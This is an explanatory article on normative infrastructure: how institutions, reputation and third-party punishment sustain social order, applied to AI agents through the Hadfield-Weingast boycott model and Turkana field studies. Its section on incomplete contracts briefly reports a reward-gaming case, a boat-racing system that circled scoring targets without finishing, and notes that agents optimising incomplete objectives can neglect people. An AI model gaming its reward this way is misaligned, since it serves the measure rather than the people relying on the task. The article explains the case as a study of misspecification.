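# Normative infrastructure: how institutions, reputation and social enforcement sustain order among people and AI agents

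## What normative infrastructure is

Normative infrastructure is the set of institutions, enforcement practices and channels of information by which a group decides what behaviour is acceptable and gives that judgement consequences. It includes courts and statutes, as well as gossip, a raised eyebrow, and an argument in an office kitchen about whether it was all right to leave the milk out. The concept comes from Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, who developed it to explain how law works and has since applied it to research on artificial intelligence. It matters there because companies are releasing AI agents, systems that plan and act on their own over many steps, into communities whose rules nobody has fully written down.

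### A first day at a care home

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents, starts with the example of a new employee's first day at a care home. The employee has to find out where to walk in the common room without disturbing residents, when it is acceptable to change the television channel, and how residents line up for snacks. No handbook covers these rules, so the employee learns them by watching others and noticing corrections and disapproving looks. Colleagues expect the employee to follow the rules fairly soon and to help enforce them.

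The employee is a *newcomer*, an agent that enters a group without knowing its rules. Suppose the staff think it is wrong to change the channel during the afternoon film but fine to change it afterwards. That is a *classification*, a labelling of behaviour as acceptable or punishable in a given group. Whatever produces the shared labelling is the group's *classification institution*. It may be unspoken custom or the word of the longest-serving nurse in a care home, and it is mostly legislatures and courts in a country. A *sanction* is any penalty that someone imposes for a behaviour, from a frown or a refusal to trade to expulsion.

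Who imposes a sanction matters. A resident who snaps at the employee for blocking her view is retaliating on her own account, while a colleague who was not watching television and takes the employee aside later is engaging in *third-party punishment*. This is a sanction from someone who was not the victim, guided by the group's shared classification. A group has a *normative social order* when most members avoid what the group classifies as wrong, most also help to punish it, and the pattern holds over time.

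Some of the home's rules protect people. A clear path, for example, matters to a resident with a walking frame. Other rules may be arbitrary. Residents are no better off if the snack queue runs along the window instead of the wall, yet staff will correct a newcomer who stands in the wrong place just as firmly as they enforce the protective rules. Researchers call a rule like this a *silly rule*, meaning that people enforce it even though its content doesn't directly affect anyone's welfare.

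To fit in, the employee needs *normative competence*, the ability to detect sanctions, trace them to the behaviour that caused them, and predict what the group will accept and enforce. *Normative compliance* means keeping to the group's classifications even when a violation would probably go unpunished, as on a night shift with no colleagues around. A highly competent employee could use that skill to break rules only when it is safe. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell therefore describe a competent agent as effective and a compliant one as trustworthy.

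### What people use it for

People use this infrastructure to learn from institutions what counts as wrong, to predict who will follow and enforce the rules, and to choose partners based on their reputations.

People need to consult an institution when custom gives no clear answer. In *Interview with Gillian Hadfield* (Patel, 2025), Hadfield gives the example of a group that disapproves of anyone who sits under a tree while others work. One of its bow makers then stops making bows and spends the day supervising apprentices. If members disagree about whether this is idleness or a new kind of work, some will punish the bow maker and others will not, and the old rule will lose its force. On Hadfield's account, growing societies kept meeting such cases and turned to elders, chieftains, councils and eventually courts for a single answer.

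Even when a rule and the facts are plain, an institution still has to settle whether the rule was broken. In an experiment that Hadfield described in AI2050's *Community Perspective*, researchers asked some people whether the clothing in an image had short sleeves, and asked others whether the same clothing broke a rule against short sleeves. The second group was generally less likely to say the clothing broke the rule than the first group was to say it had short sleeves. Hadfield suspects that people who know they are making a normative judgement also weigh fairness and the stability of the system, though the experiment did not test that explanation.

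The second use is predicting which rules people uphold in practice, since a rule may exist only on paper. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How can researching normativity help us align AI with human values?* gives the example of a red light. The light means stop, but a driver who sees many cars run it on an empty road at night may conclude that people there accept this. People constantly gather such evidence without trying to. A commuter on a bus, for example, notices how passengers react when nobody gives up a seat to a pregnant woman. Hadfield puts more weight on such reactions than on compliance, because they show whether the group still supports the rule. Formal law also depends on how people respond to violations, so a statute changes little if the police will not make arrests and judges will not issue rulings under it.

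Reputation lets people judge someone by conduct they did not witness. Merchants who refuse to deal with a trader known for breaking contracts protect themselves and penalise the trader. Reputation can also reward good conduct. A nurse known for covering colleagues' shifts may get cover even from people she has never helped. This is *indirect reciprocity*, cooperation that lasts because people help those with a record of helping others.

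### Where the concept comes from

Hadfield trained in economics and law at Stanford in the 1980s and came to think that scholars of legal institutions had little theory of what law is. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, reviewed the social science and found that it usually assumes either that a government already exists that can force people to obey, or that people already have a taste for fairness or for obeying the law. The first assumption is no help to a country trying to build the rule of law from nothing, and the second doesn't explain why people have that taste. Hadfield and Weingast (2012), in *What is Law?*, had already modelled an alternative in which ordinary people punish wrongdoers collectively, using a shared classification to decide whom to punish.

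Around 2016 Hadfield began discussing these ideas with her son, the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell, and with others who worked on AI safety. This led to *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018), which uses the term "external normative infrastructure" for what a worker consults when a contract doesn't cover a situation. Hadfield now leads the Normativity Lab at Johns Hopkins, where computer scientists, cognitive scientists and lawyers study human normative systems and apply the results to AI design.

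The theory treats a group's rules as instruments and does not claim that they are good. People with separate goals need some way to deter conduct that hurts them all, and they can only do so by acting together. The members need not be human. Hadfield told Patel that a community of only AI agents would need rules too, provided the agents depended on one another for specialised work and exchange. Under this argument, a single superintelligence that needed nobody would have no reason to take part.

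Normative infrastructure is close to the older idea of institutions. In *Transaction Costs, Institutions, and Economic Performance*, the economist Douglass North called institutions "the rules of the game in a society". He used the term to cover formal constraints such as laws, informal ones such as conventions, and the enforcement of both. In his lecture in UNU-WIDER's *The Contribution of the New Institutional Economics*, he added that governments can change formal rules overnight, while informal ones change very slowly.

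Normative infrastructure overlaps with much of what North calls institutions, and Hadfield and her co-authors use the word "institution" as broadly as he does. But they separate the labelling of acts from the willingness to punish them, which North's definition combines. They then ask what leads many separate people to punish the same acts. Hadfield and Weingast also criticize North and others who studied cooperation without a strong state for continuing to equate law with state enforcement.

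The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri explains social norms in terms of shared expectations: what people expect others to do, and what they believe others think they ought to do. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) calls these empirical and normative expectations, and warns that people may censor themselves or avoid useful deviations when the two diverge. Bicchieri's approach can identify norms that behaviour hides. If every carer uses a phone in the corridor but thinks it wrong, an observer who only counted phones would wrongly conclude that the norm permits it. Hadfield's framework accepts that norms can consist of such beliefs, and also explains what produces the beliefs and how punishment keeps them credible. A newcomer can therefore examine those sources and punishments when beliefs are unclear or changing.

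### Why instructions to an AI agent run out

Economists have long studied how one party, the principal, can get another, the agent, to act in the principal's interest. The ideal tool would be a complete contingent contract, which fixes the agent's reward for every action in every possible state of the world. Nobody writes such a contract, because people cannot foresee every circumstance, drafting takes time, and courts cannot verify some of the facts that matter. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose, expecting to renegotiate or to let a judge with better information fill it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Neither side means it to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment if the peas arrive rotten, even though the promise looks complete.

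A reward function is the corresponding device in machine learning. It assigns a value to each combination of situation and action, and training pushes the system towards high values. Designers can check it only against the situations they thought of. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle around point-scoring targets without finishing the race. A designer can fix that reward, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield claim that nobody can fix every faulty reward in advance, so misspecification is routine and largely unavoidable.

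Gaps in a contract also do less obvious harm by drawing effort away from whatever it doesn't measure. Teachers paid by test scores will spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. An AI agent that optimises an incomplete objective can likewise shift resources away from people and values that the objective omits.

Human workers still manage with incomplete contracts, and the paper uses an example to explain why. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and earns a reward for each one. After deployment, a vase of water stands in its path, and the robot knocks it over because the reward does not account for vases. A person hired on the same terms would walk around it. If she knocked it over, her employer might deduct the damage from her pay or dismiss her, other employers might hear of it, and she might feel ashamed. Her real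 reward is the pay per box minus the sanctions she expects, which she infers from the norms and laws around her.

The rule "avoid breaking things" would not be enough. The boxes might hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, in which case nobody would care about the vase. Or the vase might be sacred, and the patients might believe that breaking it would anger the gods and hinder their recovery. The worker's common sense here is a judgement about what her community would punish, which varies from place to place. The community's norms and laws also have gaps, because general rules never settle every case. In a hard case, the worker can ask a lawyer or go to court.

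An AI agent may lack each of these supports. Software does not automatically face anything like dismissal or shame, although Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that designers could build a counterpart by attaching a loss to any action that the system predicts a community would judge wrongful. A model that answers questions or writes summaries does not observe how bystanders react to other people's behavior. Hadfield (2025), in *Alignment is social*, doubts that institutions made for people will be legible to agents working at machine speed and volume.

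If an agent failed to read the rules, the harm would extend beyond its employer. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) warns that agents taking over human roles may strain and eventually break the norms and institutions that humans maintain. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) now includes institutions for AI agents among its priorities and says it is unclear whether existing institutions will adapt fast enough.

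### The alternative of fixed values

Most developers instead train acceptable behaviour into the model beforehand. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers use their choices to train a reward model that guides the system's training. In constitutional AI, developers write a short list of principles, and the model uses them to criticise and rewrite its own answers and to generate further training examples.

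These methods have several strengths. Stańczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, point out that constitutional AI scales because it does not need a human judgement for every case. Written principles can draw on expert advice, public input or human rights documents, so they need not reflect only the developer's views. Models are also fairly good at following a rule once a developer states it. When Li and colleagues told OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the hidden rule of a simulated community, it finished its task without a violation in 90.7% of trials, compared with 44.0% when it had to infer the rule from what others did and what they punished.

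Hadfield objects that some rules cannot be stated in advance. A constitution, she argues, means little without courts and procedures to decide what "due process" requires in a given dispute, and a model trained only on the text lacks those institutions. Her favourite example is Google's Gemini, which in 2024 drew German soldiers of 1943 as ethnically diverse. A human illustrator would have asked whether the pictures were for a history lesson or, say, a stage musical. The example illustrates the problem but doesn't prove it incurable, since a better-drafted instruction might also have fixed that case. Better drafting is less able to deal with rules that change over time. Mask rules shifted repeatedly during the COVID-19 pandemic, and training data from one month would have misled a model in another.

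An audience member at Hadfield's talk asked whether each person already carries a model of the shared norms, which training could extract. Hadfield agreed that people do and said an AI system should build one too, but that it must keep checking the model against what institutions and other people are doing now. Training can supply a good first guess about a community's norms, so the remaining disagreement is over how far an agent should rely on that guess once it is operating in the community.

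Fixed values also have an advantage in a community with bad norms, where an agent that reads and follows local norms, whatever their content, will follow the bad ones. Hadfield concedes that terrible value systems exist, calls them a human problem, and regards it as undemocratic for researchers to choose the good values for everyone. That is a fair complaint about who decides, but it does not protect someone whom a community mistreats, whereas a few trained-in limits might.

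Stańczak and colleagues, including Hadfield, also raise an objection to the contract analogy. They argue that comparing alignment to an incomplete contract makes it look like a problem of designers lacking information, when the political question of who decides what these systems should aim at comes first. On this view, the gaps in a model's instructions are partly an opportunity, because the people who live with the system can help fill them.

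## How buyers coordinate a boycott: a model of law without police

In their 2012 article on collective punishment, Hadfield and Weingast modeled a market without bailiffs or any other officials who could force a trader to pay for breaking a contract. They proved that buyers who each pursue their own profit can still keep a seller honest, provided that an institution tells them all what counts as cheating and its verdicts suit each buyer well enough.

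### Two buyers and a seller

One seller deals with two buyers, A and B, period after period without end. The two contracts are separate, and neither buyer cares what happens to the other. Each period runs as follows:

1. Each buyer decides whether to order, and pays in advance.
2. The seller may find a way to save money on one of the two orders, such as a slower carrier or cheaper packaging, and decides whether to use it.
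3. Both buyers see what the seller delivered to each of them.
4. A buyer who thinks the seller has cheated her says so.

The only sanction available is a boycott, which means buying nothing in the next period.

Suppose a seller charges 100 and a proper delivery costs 50, so an honest sale earns 50. Cheating one buyer saves the seller the 50 delivery cost. The seller values next period's money at 80% of today's, so each sale lost next period costs 40 in today's terms.

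| Who boycotts next period | Seller's gain from cheating | Seller's loss | What the seller does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50 | 0 | Cheats |
| One buyer | 50 | 40 | Cheats |
| Both buyers | 50 | 80 | Delivers properly |

Let P be the price, c the cost of a proper delivery and δ the discount factor (0.8 here). One buyer's boycott deters the seller only if c < δ(P − c), while a boycott by two buyers deters the seller if c < 2δ(P − c). Hadfield and Weingast study the cases where two buyers are enough to deter the seller but one is not.

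A lone buyer could impose a larger loss by staying away longer. In this example, two periods of absence would cost the seller 72, more than the gain from cheating, but the model limits boycotts to one period. Hadfield and Weingast defend the focus on joint action by pointing out that two buyers inflict the loss sooner, and that a lone buyer's threat protects only herself.

Buyers also lose from a boycott. Suppose a buyer pays 100 per period for goods that are worth 200 to her if the seller delivers properly and nothing if the seller cheats, and that the seller gets a chance to cheat her in one period out of five. If the seller never cheats, the buyer makes 100 per period. If the seller takes every chance, the buyer still makes 60 on average (four-fifths of 200, minus the price of 100). She would therefore keep buying from a dishonest seller, and a boycott costs her 60 per period.

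### When the buyers disagree about cheating

Hadfield and Weingast assume that each buyer has a private standard for what counts as cheating, which neither the other buyer nor the seller can practically find out. Two reasonable buyers may have different standards because they run their businesses differently. Most earlier models of reputation and collective punishment assumed that everyone recognises cheating when they see it.

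Suppose A keeps no stock and needs parts on the agreed day, while B has a full warehouse and doesn't mind a week's delay. B resells the goods as gifts and needs the printed boxes, which A throws away. Only A sees a reason to boycott if the seller delivers late to A, and only B does if the seller sends B plain boxes. Each time, the seller gains 50 and loses 40 from the single boycott, so it goes on doing both. With these numbers, a seller who is sure that the victim will boycott is deterred only if the other buyer is more than 25% likely to join.

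The victim's announcement alone that she had been cheated would not help, even if the other buyer always believed her. If the seller cannot predict what she will complain about, the seller cannot avoid it, so the threat of a boycott does not change how the seller delivers.

Now suppose that both buyers follow the rulings of a merchants' guild that treats late delivery and missing boxes as breaches. The guild cannot fine anyone. It only publishes its reasoning and, when a buyer complains, announces whether the seller broke the contract. Both buyers can respond to the same verdict, and the seller can predict it. Cheating either buyer would cost the seller 80, so the seller stops. Hadfield and Weingast's examples of classification institutions include rabbinical teachings, the Dutch merchants' guild and the Archbishop of Hamburg.

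### Why anyone would pay to punish

With a shared classification, buyers know when to punish a seller, but they still need a reason to do it. By the time a boycott is due, the seller has already cheated, and staying away will not get the victim her money back. If A was the victim, B has to give up 60 over a wrong done to A. A self-interested buyer would keep buying, and a seller who understood that would ignore the threat of a boycott. Game theorists call such a threat non-credible.

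People may punish wrongdoers because they like doing so, or because they get angry enough to do it even at a loss to themselves. Laboratory subjects in many societies do pay to punish. But it isn't obvious how this taste could last, since people who leave the punishing to others enjoy the same good behaviour without the sacrifice and should do better over time. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010) offered an evolutionary explanation in which punishers first signal their willingness and act only if enough others are willing, so they rarely waste the effort. A taste for punishing still doesn't settle what to punish, so in the example, an angry A and an angry B would boycott over different things.

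Another answer is that the group also punishes those who fail to punish. Boyd and Richerson showed in 1992 that natural selection can then favour punishing, and models of medieval trade have used the same device. It assumes that people can see who shirked, that they agree shirking was wrong, and that somebody will punish the shirker even at a loss to themselves. That last assumption needs explaining just as much as the original punishment did. The answer also would not work in Hadfield and Weingast's market, because only the seller trades with both buyers, and the seller has no wish to punish a buyer for being too lenient.

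Their own answer is that a buyer who boycotts signals that she still finds the guild's rulings worth supporting. Neither buyer knows for certain whether the other does, because each judges the rulings by a private standard. If the guild declares a breach and B keeps buying, A and the seller conclude that B has given up on the guild. A then has no reason to boycott alone in future, and the seller can cheat them both. B must therefore either lose 60 now by boycotting or lose the protection of the guild's rules for good.

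The value of that protection depends on how often the guild agrees with B. Let r be the share of the conduct she regards as cheating that the guild also classifies as a breach. Deterring that conduct is worth 40r to her in each later period, because she would otherwise lose goods worth 200 one time in five. With the discount factor of 0.8, these benefits are worth 160r today. She boycotts if 160r is more than 60, so r must be above three-eighths. If she thinks there is a one-in-four chance that A won't join her, the expected benefit falls to 120r and r must be above one-half. Hadfield and Weingast call a classification that passes this test "sufficiently convergent". A buyer may find such a classification worth defending even if it misses much of the conduct she objects to.

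The signalling answer needs no special feelings, but it assumes a lot about what people notice and infer. Everyone must see who boycotted and must read one buyer's absence from a boycott as a loss of faith in the institution. Real groups surely forgive more than that, and Hadfield and Weingast think a version in which buyers wait for several failures might also work, though they have not proved it. They have also not solved the problem of large markets. Each buyer is indispensable when there are only two, but in a market of a thousand, a buyer who stays out of the boycott saves her 60 and the seller may hardly notice. Hadfield and Weingast reply that her absence still makes others a little less confident in the order, so she loses something by free riding. That is a weaker incentive than the one in their proof, and it probably works best in groups small enough for people to notice who is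 missing.

### What the institution has to be like

The same calculation shows what kind of institution can sustain a boycott. Suppose the seller has delivered late to A, and B is deciding whether to boycott the seller.

B first needs to know the guild's verdict. She must also be confident that A and the seller know it, that they know she knows it, and so on, which game theorists call common knowledge. The guild's rules must therefore be public, clear and free of contradictions. The damage from vague rules extends beyond one failed boycott, because if B keeps buying, A can't tell whether B has lost faith in the guild or read the rule differently.

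Uniqueness matters for a similar reason. If A follows the guild and B follows the bishop, both may boycott when told to, but never at the same time. Someone also needs the authority to settle questions that the guild's rules leave open. Hadfield and Weingast call this "authoritative stewardship" and suggest that it explains why a mature legal system usually has one supreme court. In medieval Iceland, which had no central enforcement agency, an official called the Law Speaker filled this role.

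B gives up 60 today to preserve rules that will benefit her over many later periods, so she needs the classification to be *stable*. A seller needs a rule to last only from the choice of carrier until the verdict, and could accept a different rule every period.

*Generality* lets B work out how the guild would treat cases that have not come up yet. Only she knows what she may order next year, and the guild cannot list every possible dispute in advance. She can predict much more from a rule that anything over four days past the agreed date is late, or from a past decision with reasons she can apply to her own case, than from a ruling that one particular crate was late. Her predictions are useful only if the guild also applies its rules to future conduct and decides cases in line with what it has announced.

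*Neutrality* and *impersonal reasoning* make the verdict independent of who gives it. If the guild's judge has money in the seller's business, B and everyone else have to predict the judge's interests as well as the rule. Likewise, A cannot offer her own private standard as the common one, because B could not check it and would suspect A of bending it to suit herself. B will also want a hearing for unusual cases, where she can explain why the printed boxes mattered. An open process like this makes her more confident that the guild will agree with her often enough.

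Finally, the guild must offer something to every buyer whose boycott it needs. If it ruled only on A's complaints, r would be zero for B and she would never join. Hadfield and Weingast call this universality, but it is limited. If there is a third buyer, C, a peasant whose business the seller can do without, the guild can ignore every wrong done to C and the order will stay stable. Hadfield and Weingast wrote in their 2014 review that universality requires getting rid of systems of privilege, but the model's implications are closer to what they conceded in a footnote, that universality covers only the people who are essential to enforcement.

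The legal philosopher Lon Fuller had already proposed much of this list in *The Morality of Law* (1964). He described law as "the enterprise of subjecting human conduct to the governance of rules" and gave eight marks of it: rules should be general, public, prospective, clear, consistent, stable, possible to obey, and applied as announced. Hadfield and Weingast's account includes all of these except possibility, though buyers who lose something in every boycott would have little reason to want a rule that no seller could keep. Hadfield and Weingast add uniqueness, neutral reasoning and an open process. Other legal philosophers, including Joseph Raz and Jeremy Waldron, had already argued for neutral courts and fair hearings.

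Hadfield and Weingast differ from Fuller more in their reasons than in their lists. Fuller was concerned with the people who have to obey. Nobody can follow a secret or retroactive rule, and he thought that governing people by rules they can follow respects them as agents responsible for their own choices. Hadfield and Weingast focus instead on the buyers who have to carry out the punishment. These buyers have no preference for fairness, but they want clear, stable, neutral rules because a boycott would fail without them.

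The proof shows that the boycott can hold when the classification is unambiguous and suits both buyers well enough. It does not show that every attribute is necessary. The 2012 article presents the case for impersonal reasoning and open hearings partly as conjecture, but the 2014 review claims that order is possible "only if" the institution has such features. The model also does not explain where the guild came from or why the buyers settled on it rather than the bishop.

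### Police and judges also have to choose

Kaushik Basu, a former chief economist of the World Bank, thinks economists need to explain why the police enforce the law, even in a modern state where they can punish the seller whatever the buyers do. LSE's *The Amartya Sen Lecture 2015* (2015) reports a talk in which he complained that economists treat police, courts and magistrates as robots that apply the law automatically. The law is only ink on paper, and the officials who are supposed to act on it have interests of their own.

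Basu (2018) illustrates this point with a game in *The Republic of Beliefs*. Two people can each cooperate or cheat. They get 7 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 8 and the other gets 1. Each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. The textbook remedy is a fine of 2 for cheating, which cuts the lone cheater's payoff to 6 and makes cooperation the better choice.

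Basu then added the person who is supposed to impose the fine. This enforcer gets 1 for applying the law. For not applying it, the enforcer gets 2 if anyone cheats and nothing if nobody does. If all three choose at the same time, there are two stable outcomes. In one, both people cooperate and the enforcer is ready to fine cheaters. In the other, both cheat and the enforcer doesn't fine them. Passing a law can lead everyone to expect the first outcome, even though it changes none of these payoffs. Once they all expect it, none of them gains by acting differently.

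But the good outcome is fragile. An enforcer who could see the cheating before deciding would take the 2 rather than impose the fine, so the fine has the same credibility problem as the boycott. Basu gives many real examples of officials doing this. In ThePrint, an Indian news site, he wrote that police and magistrates ignore violations of many well-drafted Indian laws. According to his 2018 slides, 54% of the grain in India's public distribution system, which is meant to supply subsidised food, was diverted in 2004–05, and 44% was still being diverted three years later.

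Robert Sugden, another economist, reviewed an earlier book of Basu's in 2004 and concluded that law enforcement is itself a social convention. In *Rights, Co-operation and Welfare*, Sugden (2005) treats a convention as a rule that each person has an interest in following as long as the others follow it. A police officer makes an arrest expecting a prosecutor to bring charges, and the prosecutor expects a judge to hear the case. Without these expectations, the officer would have little reason to make the arrest. Sugden adds that a rule tends to gain moral force when nearly everyone follows it and those who follow it benefit when the people they deal with follow it too. The convention could therefore give officials a sense of duty that helps support it.

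Hadfield and Weingast accept that enforcement depends on what people expect of one another, but they think Basu and others make the problem too easy by treating it like choosing a side of the road. Agreement is enough there, because nobody wants to drive on the left once everyone else drives on the right. But people who punish give something up even when everyone agrees, so they also have to think the rules are worth the sacrifice. A theory that explains enforcement only as coordination would apply equally to a consistent dictatorship and to the rule of law.

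They therefore suspect that an institution that relies on citizens to punish has to keep its rules clear, stable and useful to those citizens. A government that relied entirely on its own force would, in their view, not have to do this, but it would need enforcers to watch its enforcers. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, called their later argument that private ordering sustains the rule of law "provocative". The 2012 model cannot settle the question because it does not include a state.

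### Agents that are not human

Nothing in the buyers' reasoning is specifically human. They want profits, care about the future, watch what others do and revise their expectations. They feel no anger at a cheat and no shame at shirking. Hadfield and Weingast note that the seller could be a feudal lord and the buyers serfs. Firms or software agents could also fill these roles. Designers would have to build a taste for punishing into a software agent, but under the signalling answer, the agent only needs to be able to understand the institution's rulings, see who acts on them and work out what an absence means.

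The threat of a boycott deters an agent only if it expects to trade again. A software agent that does one job and never returns to the market has a discount factor of zero, so the threat of losing one or both buyers doesn't deter it. The threat can still deter misconduct if the loss falls on an owner who will be back next period.

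## The Turkana of Kenya: enforcing and changing rules without a state

The Turkana are a people of about a million in northern Kenya, many of them nomadic herders. They mount cattle raids with several hundred men at a time and have to enforce their rules in groups where nobody is indispensable, a case that Hadfield and Weingast's proof does not cover. They live inside the Kenyan state, but the herders keep order informally. *Turkana People*, an Arizona State University page for general readers, explains that they have no police and instead fine or beat a man who lets the others down.

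### Cowardice and desertion on cattle raids

Mathew (2017), in *How the second-order free rider problem is solved in a small-scale society*, estimates a warrior's chance of dying at about 1% per raid, so a man who goes on ten raids runs a risk of nearly 10%. The whole community benefits from raiding, and one man more or less hardly changes the outcome. A warrior who thought only of himself would free-ride, hanging back while the others fought. Most men fight anyway, and loyalty to family and friends doesn't explain why, because the members of a raiding party are mostly neither relatives nor people who see each other every day.

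Mathew and Boyd (2011), in *Punishment sustains large-scale cooperation in prestate warfare*, looked for the explanation in what happens to free riders. Sarah Mathew, an anthropologist, did nine and a half months of fieldwork between 2008 and 2010. According to the study's *Supporting Information*, she worked in a town near the ethnic border because the nomadic settlements around it were at high risk of raids. Her Turkana assistants recruited herders who had come to town to sell an animal or water their livestock, and left out its settled residents. Interviews with 118 men of warrior age produced accounts of 88 recent raids.

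Cowardice and desertion were common, and the community punished them. People criticise the offender, and his *age mates* may also beat and fine him. Age mates are men born within four to seven years of one another. They herd, raid and attend gatherings together, so they are well placed to know who ran.

The evidence comes from men in one border area recalling past raids. Mathew and Boyd also had no comparison group of Turkana who raid without punishing anyone, so they conclude only that punishment sustains the raids "at least in part".

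### Rules about who may punish

Beating a man takes effort and may make an enemy, so each age mate, like each buyer in the boycott model, has a reason to leave the punishing to others. Anyone who does this is a *second-order free rider*. Punishing second-order free riders as well can help only if people agree that failing to punish is wrong.

Mathew tested whether the Turkana think so by telling adults short stories about a warrior who sees another man act like a coward. In one version the warrior punishes the coward appropriately, and in another he does nothing. Seventy people judged this pair of stories, and 60 judged versions in which he punished too harshly or punished an innocent man. Seven questions measured their disapproval of the warrior, including whether he had done wrong, whether they would criticise or punish him, and whether they would refuse him help.

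People disapproved far more of the warrior who did nothing than of the one who punished appropriately, and even more of the warrior who went too far or accused an innocent man. They were also more likely to call a punishment wrongful if the punisher acted alone without consulting anyone, or came from outside the group responsible for punishing that offence.

Mathew found a similar pattern for adultery, where the offended man's clan may beat the offender and seize his animals. The 59 people who heard these stories disapproved more of a husband who let the matter go than of one who began appropriate sanctions. Another 38 people judged a warrior who hit back at his punishers. They mostly condoned this if he had not deserved the punishment, and disapproved if he had.

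The statistics look more precise than they are. The main test on 70 people has 488 degrees of freedom, which means it treated each person's seven answers as separate observations. The gap between punishing and doing nothing is large enough to hold up under a stricter test, but the smaller gap between doing nothing and punishing too harshly is less certain to. Mathew adds that this second comparison is uneven, because the harsh punisher commits violence while the other man fails to act.

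A more serious limitation is that nobody reported a real case of the Turkana directly punishing a second-order free rider. Mathew suggests that such people may be rare or hard to spot. Punishing is also less of a burden than fighting, so milder consequences may be enough to make people do it. The stories show that the Turkana have rules about punishing, known as *meta-norms*, but not how much those rules motivate people to punish.

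The rules set the Turkana apart from many laboratory subjects, who, when given a chance to punish shirkers, often use it to punish those who enforce cooperation. Mathew suspects that informal meta-norms decay once courts and police take over. They have not decayed everywhere, though. *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies*, a survey of gossip, ostracism and confrontation, found that each country had consistent rules about when these responses are appropriate, largely regardless of the kind of offence. These sanctions are much milder than a beating, which states usually reserve for themselves or forbid.

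### Changing a rule without losing order

Strict enforcement can also preserve a rule that no longer does any good. Noblit and Hadfield (2023), in *Normative Conflict and Normative Change*, point out that in models of how burdensome norms persist, a norm can be stable whether or not it benefits the group. A group therefore needs a way to replace its rules, but it cannot constantly reconsider all of them. Hadfield gives the example of people who do different jobs for a camp and need to be confident that their work will still be acceptable tomorrow and that they will get a share of the food when it arrives.

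The main account of how better norms spread is cultural group selection, in which groups with more successful rules grow or are copied by others. Hadfield, Mathew and Mwangi (2024), in *Normative Infrastructure Supports Within-Group Adaptation Among the Turkana*, argue that this process is too slow to explain rapid change inside a single group. It can only spread rules that some group already has. They propose that competition between groups also acted on meta-norms, which here include rules for classifying conduct as well as for punishing it. Over millennia, this competition would have favoured groups whose meta-norms let them try something new without falling into disorder.

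Suppose some herders start charging strangers for water from a well they dug in a dry riverbed. Disagreement over the charge could leave the group without a working rule, as in Hadfield's example of the bow maker. But if people agree on how to settle new questions, they can allow the charge this year and forbid it after a drought. The rules about who decides and who enforces the decision stay the same, so people can accept a change in what is allowed without wondering whether the other rules still hold.

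The researchers used stories again, this time with 202 people, to learn what meta-norms the Turkana have. They wanted to know how far these resemble legal order, which they regard as a broad class of arrangements that allow quick innovation without losing stability. The title of the full study states its conclusion: *Meta-norms generate stable yet adaptable normative social order in a politically decentralized society* (Mwangi, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025, *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society B*). In the Royal Society's *Diversifying cultural evolution research* (2025), Rachel Kendal, a guest editor of the issue, says the study found that groups adapt to new situations through voluntary community enforcement, with no central legal authority.

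Mathew's earlier results already show part of the resemblance to law. The Turkana want a collective judgement before anyone acts, and they assign punishment to particular people. The buyers in Hadfield and Weingast's model similarly needed a single verdict that each could expect the others to act on. The finding about change goes beyond their boycott model, which had a fixed classification and did not explain how a group could revise it. But stories about fictional people can only show how the Turkana think a rule should change. The history of a particular rule, including the dispute that unsettled it and the punishments before and after, would be stronger evidence that rules change this way in practice.

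Elsewhere, informal rules have changed at very different speeds. *Risk, sanctions and norm change* (Vriens, Andrighetto and Tummolini, 2024) tracked expectations about social distancing from June 2021 to February 2022. Both the norms and the expectations about sanctions partly followed the risk from COVID-19, but they took some time to recover when the risk rose again. Governments were also issuing rules during the pandemic, so the change was not purely informal.

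The Derung people of southern China, by contrast, keep a rule for dividing the harvest that they dislike. *A norm about harvest division* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that the Derung expect neither sanctions nor confusion if they depart from the rule, and follow it mainly to keep to tradition. Mathew, who also worked on that study, told ASU News (*New research*, 2025) that relying on tradition can make people slow to adapt but saves each generation from starting again. A rule can evidently last after people stop liking it, even when nobody enforces it, so a procedure for changing rules helps only if people are willing to use it.

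### Punishment in the laboratory and in the field

Much of the evidence that bystanders will pay to punish comes from experiments. In *Third-party punishment and social norms*, the economists Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher (2004) gave one player 100 points to keep or share with a second player, who had none. A third player, the observer, watched and had 50 points. Each point the observer spent on punishment took three from the first player and earned the observer nothing. About 60% of observers punished a player who gave away less than half, and they spent more when the player gave less. The players were anonymous, so observers could not gain a reputation for punishing.

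The philosopher Francesco Guala (2012) accepted in *Reciprocity* that such experiments show that people really are willing to punish, but disputed that this kind of punishment sustains cooperation outside the laboratory. In his reading of the anthropological record, members of small societies mostly gossip about wrongdoers, mock them or avoid them, at little risk or loss to themselves. When they do something harsher, they usually act together and with the group's approval. Guala found little sign of individuals punishing on their own initiative at substantial loss to themselves.

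People have good reason to avoid punishing alone. The review *Punishment* predicts that punished people will be less willing to cooperate if they think the punisher is competing with them. Outside the laboratory, they may also retaliate to protect their status. In a laboratory study, *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, Alam and Rai (2025) paid third parties to punish and found that the people they punished then contributed less to others. They argue that the payment made the punishment a less clear signal of the punisher's motives and the group's norms.

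Turkana punishers may profit too, since they can impose fines or seize animals. Requiring a collective decision could help people distinguish a fine from a theft, although Mathew did not test this.

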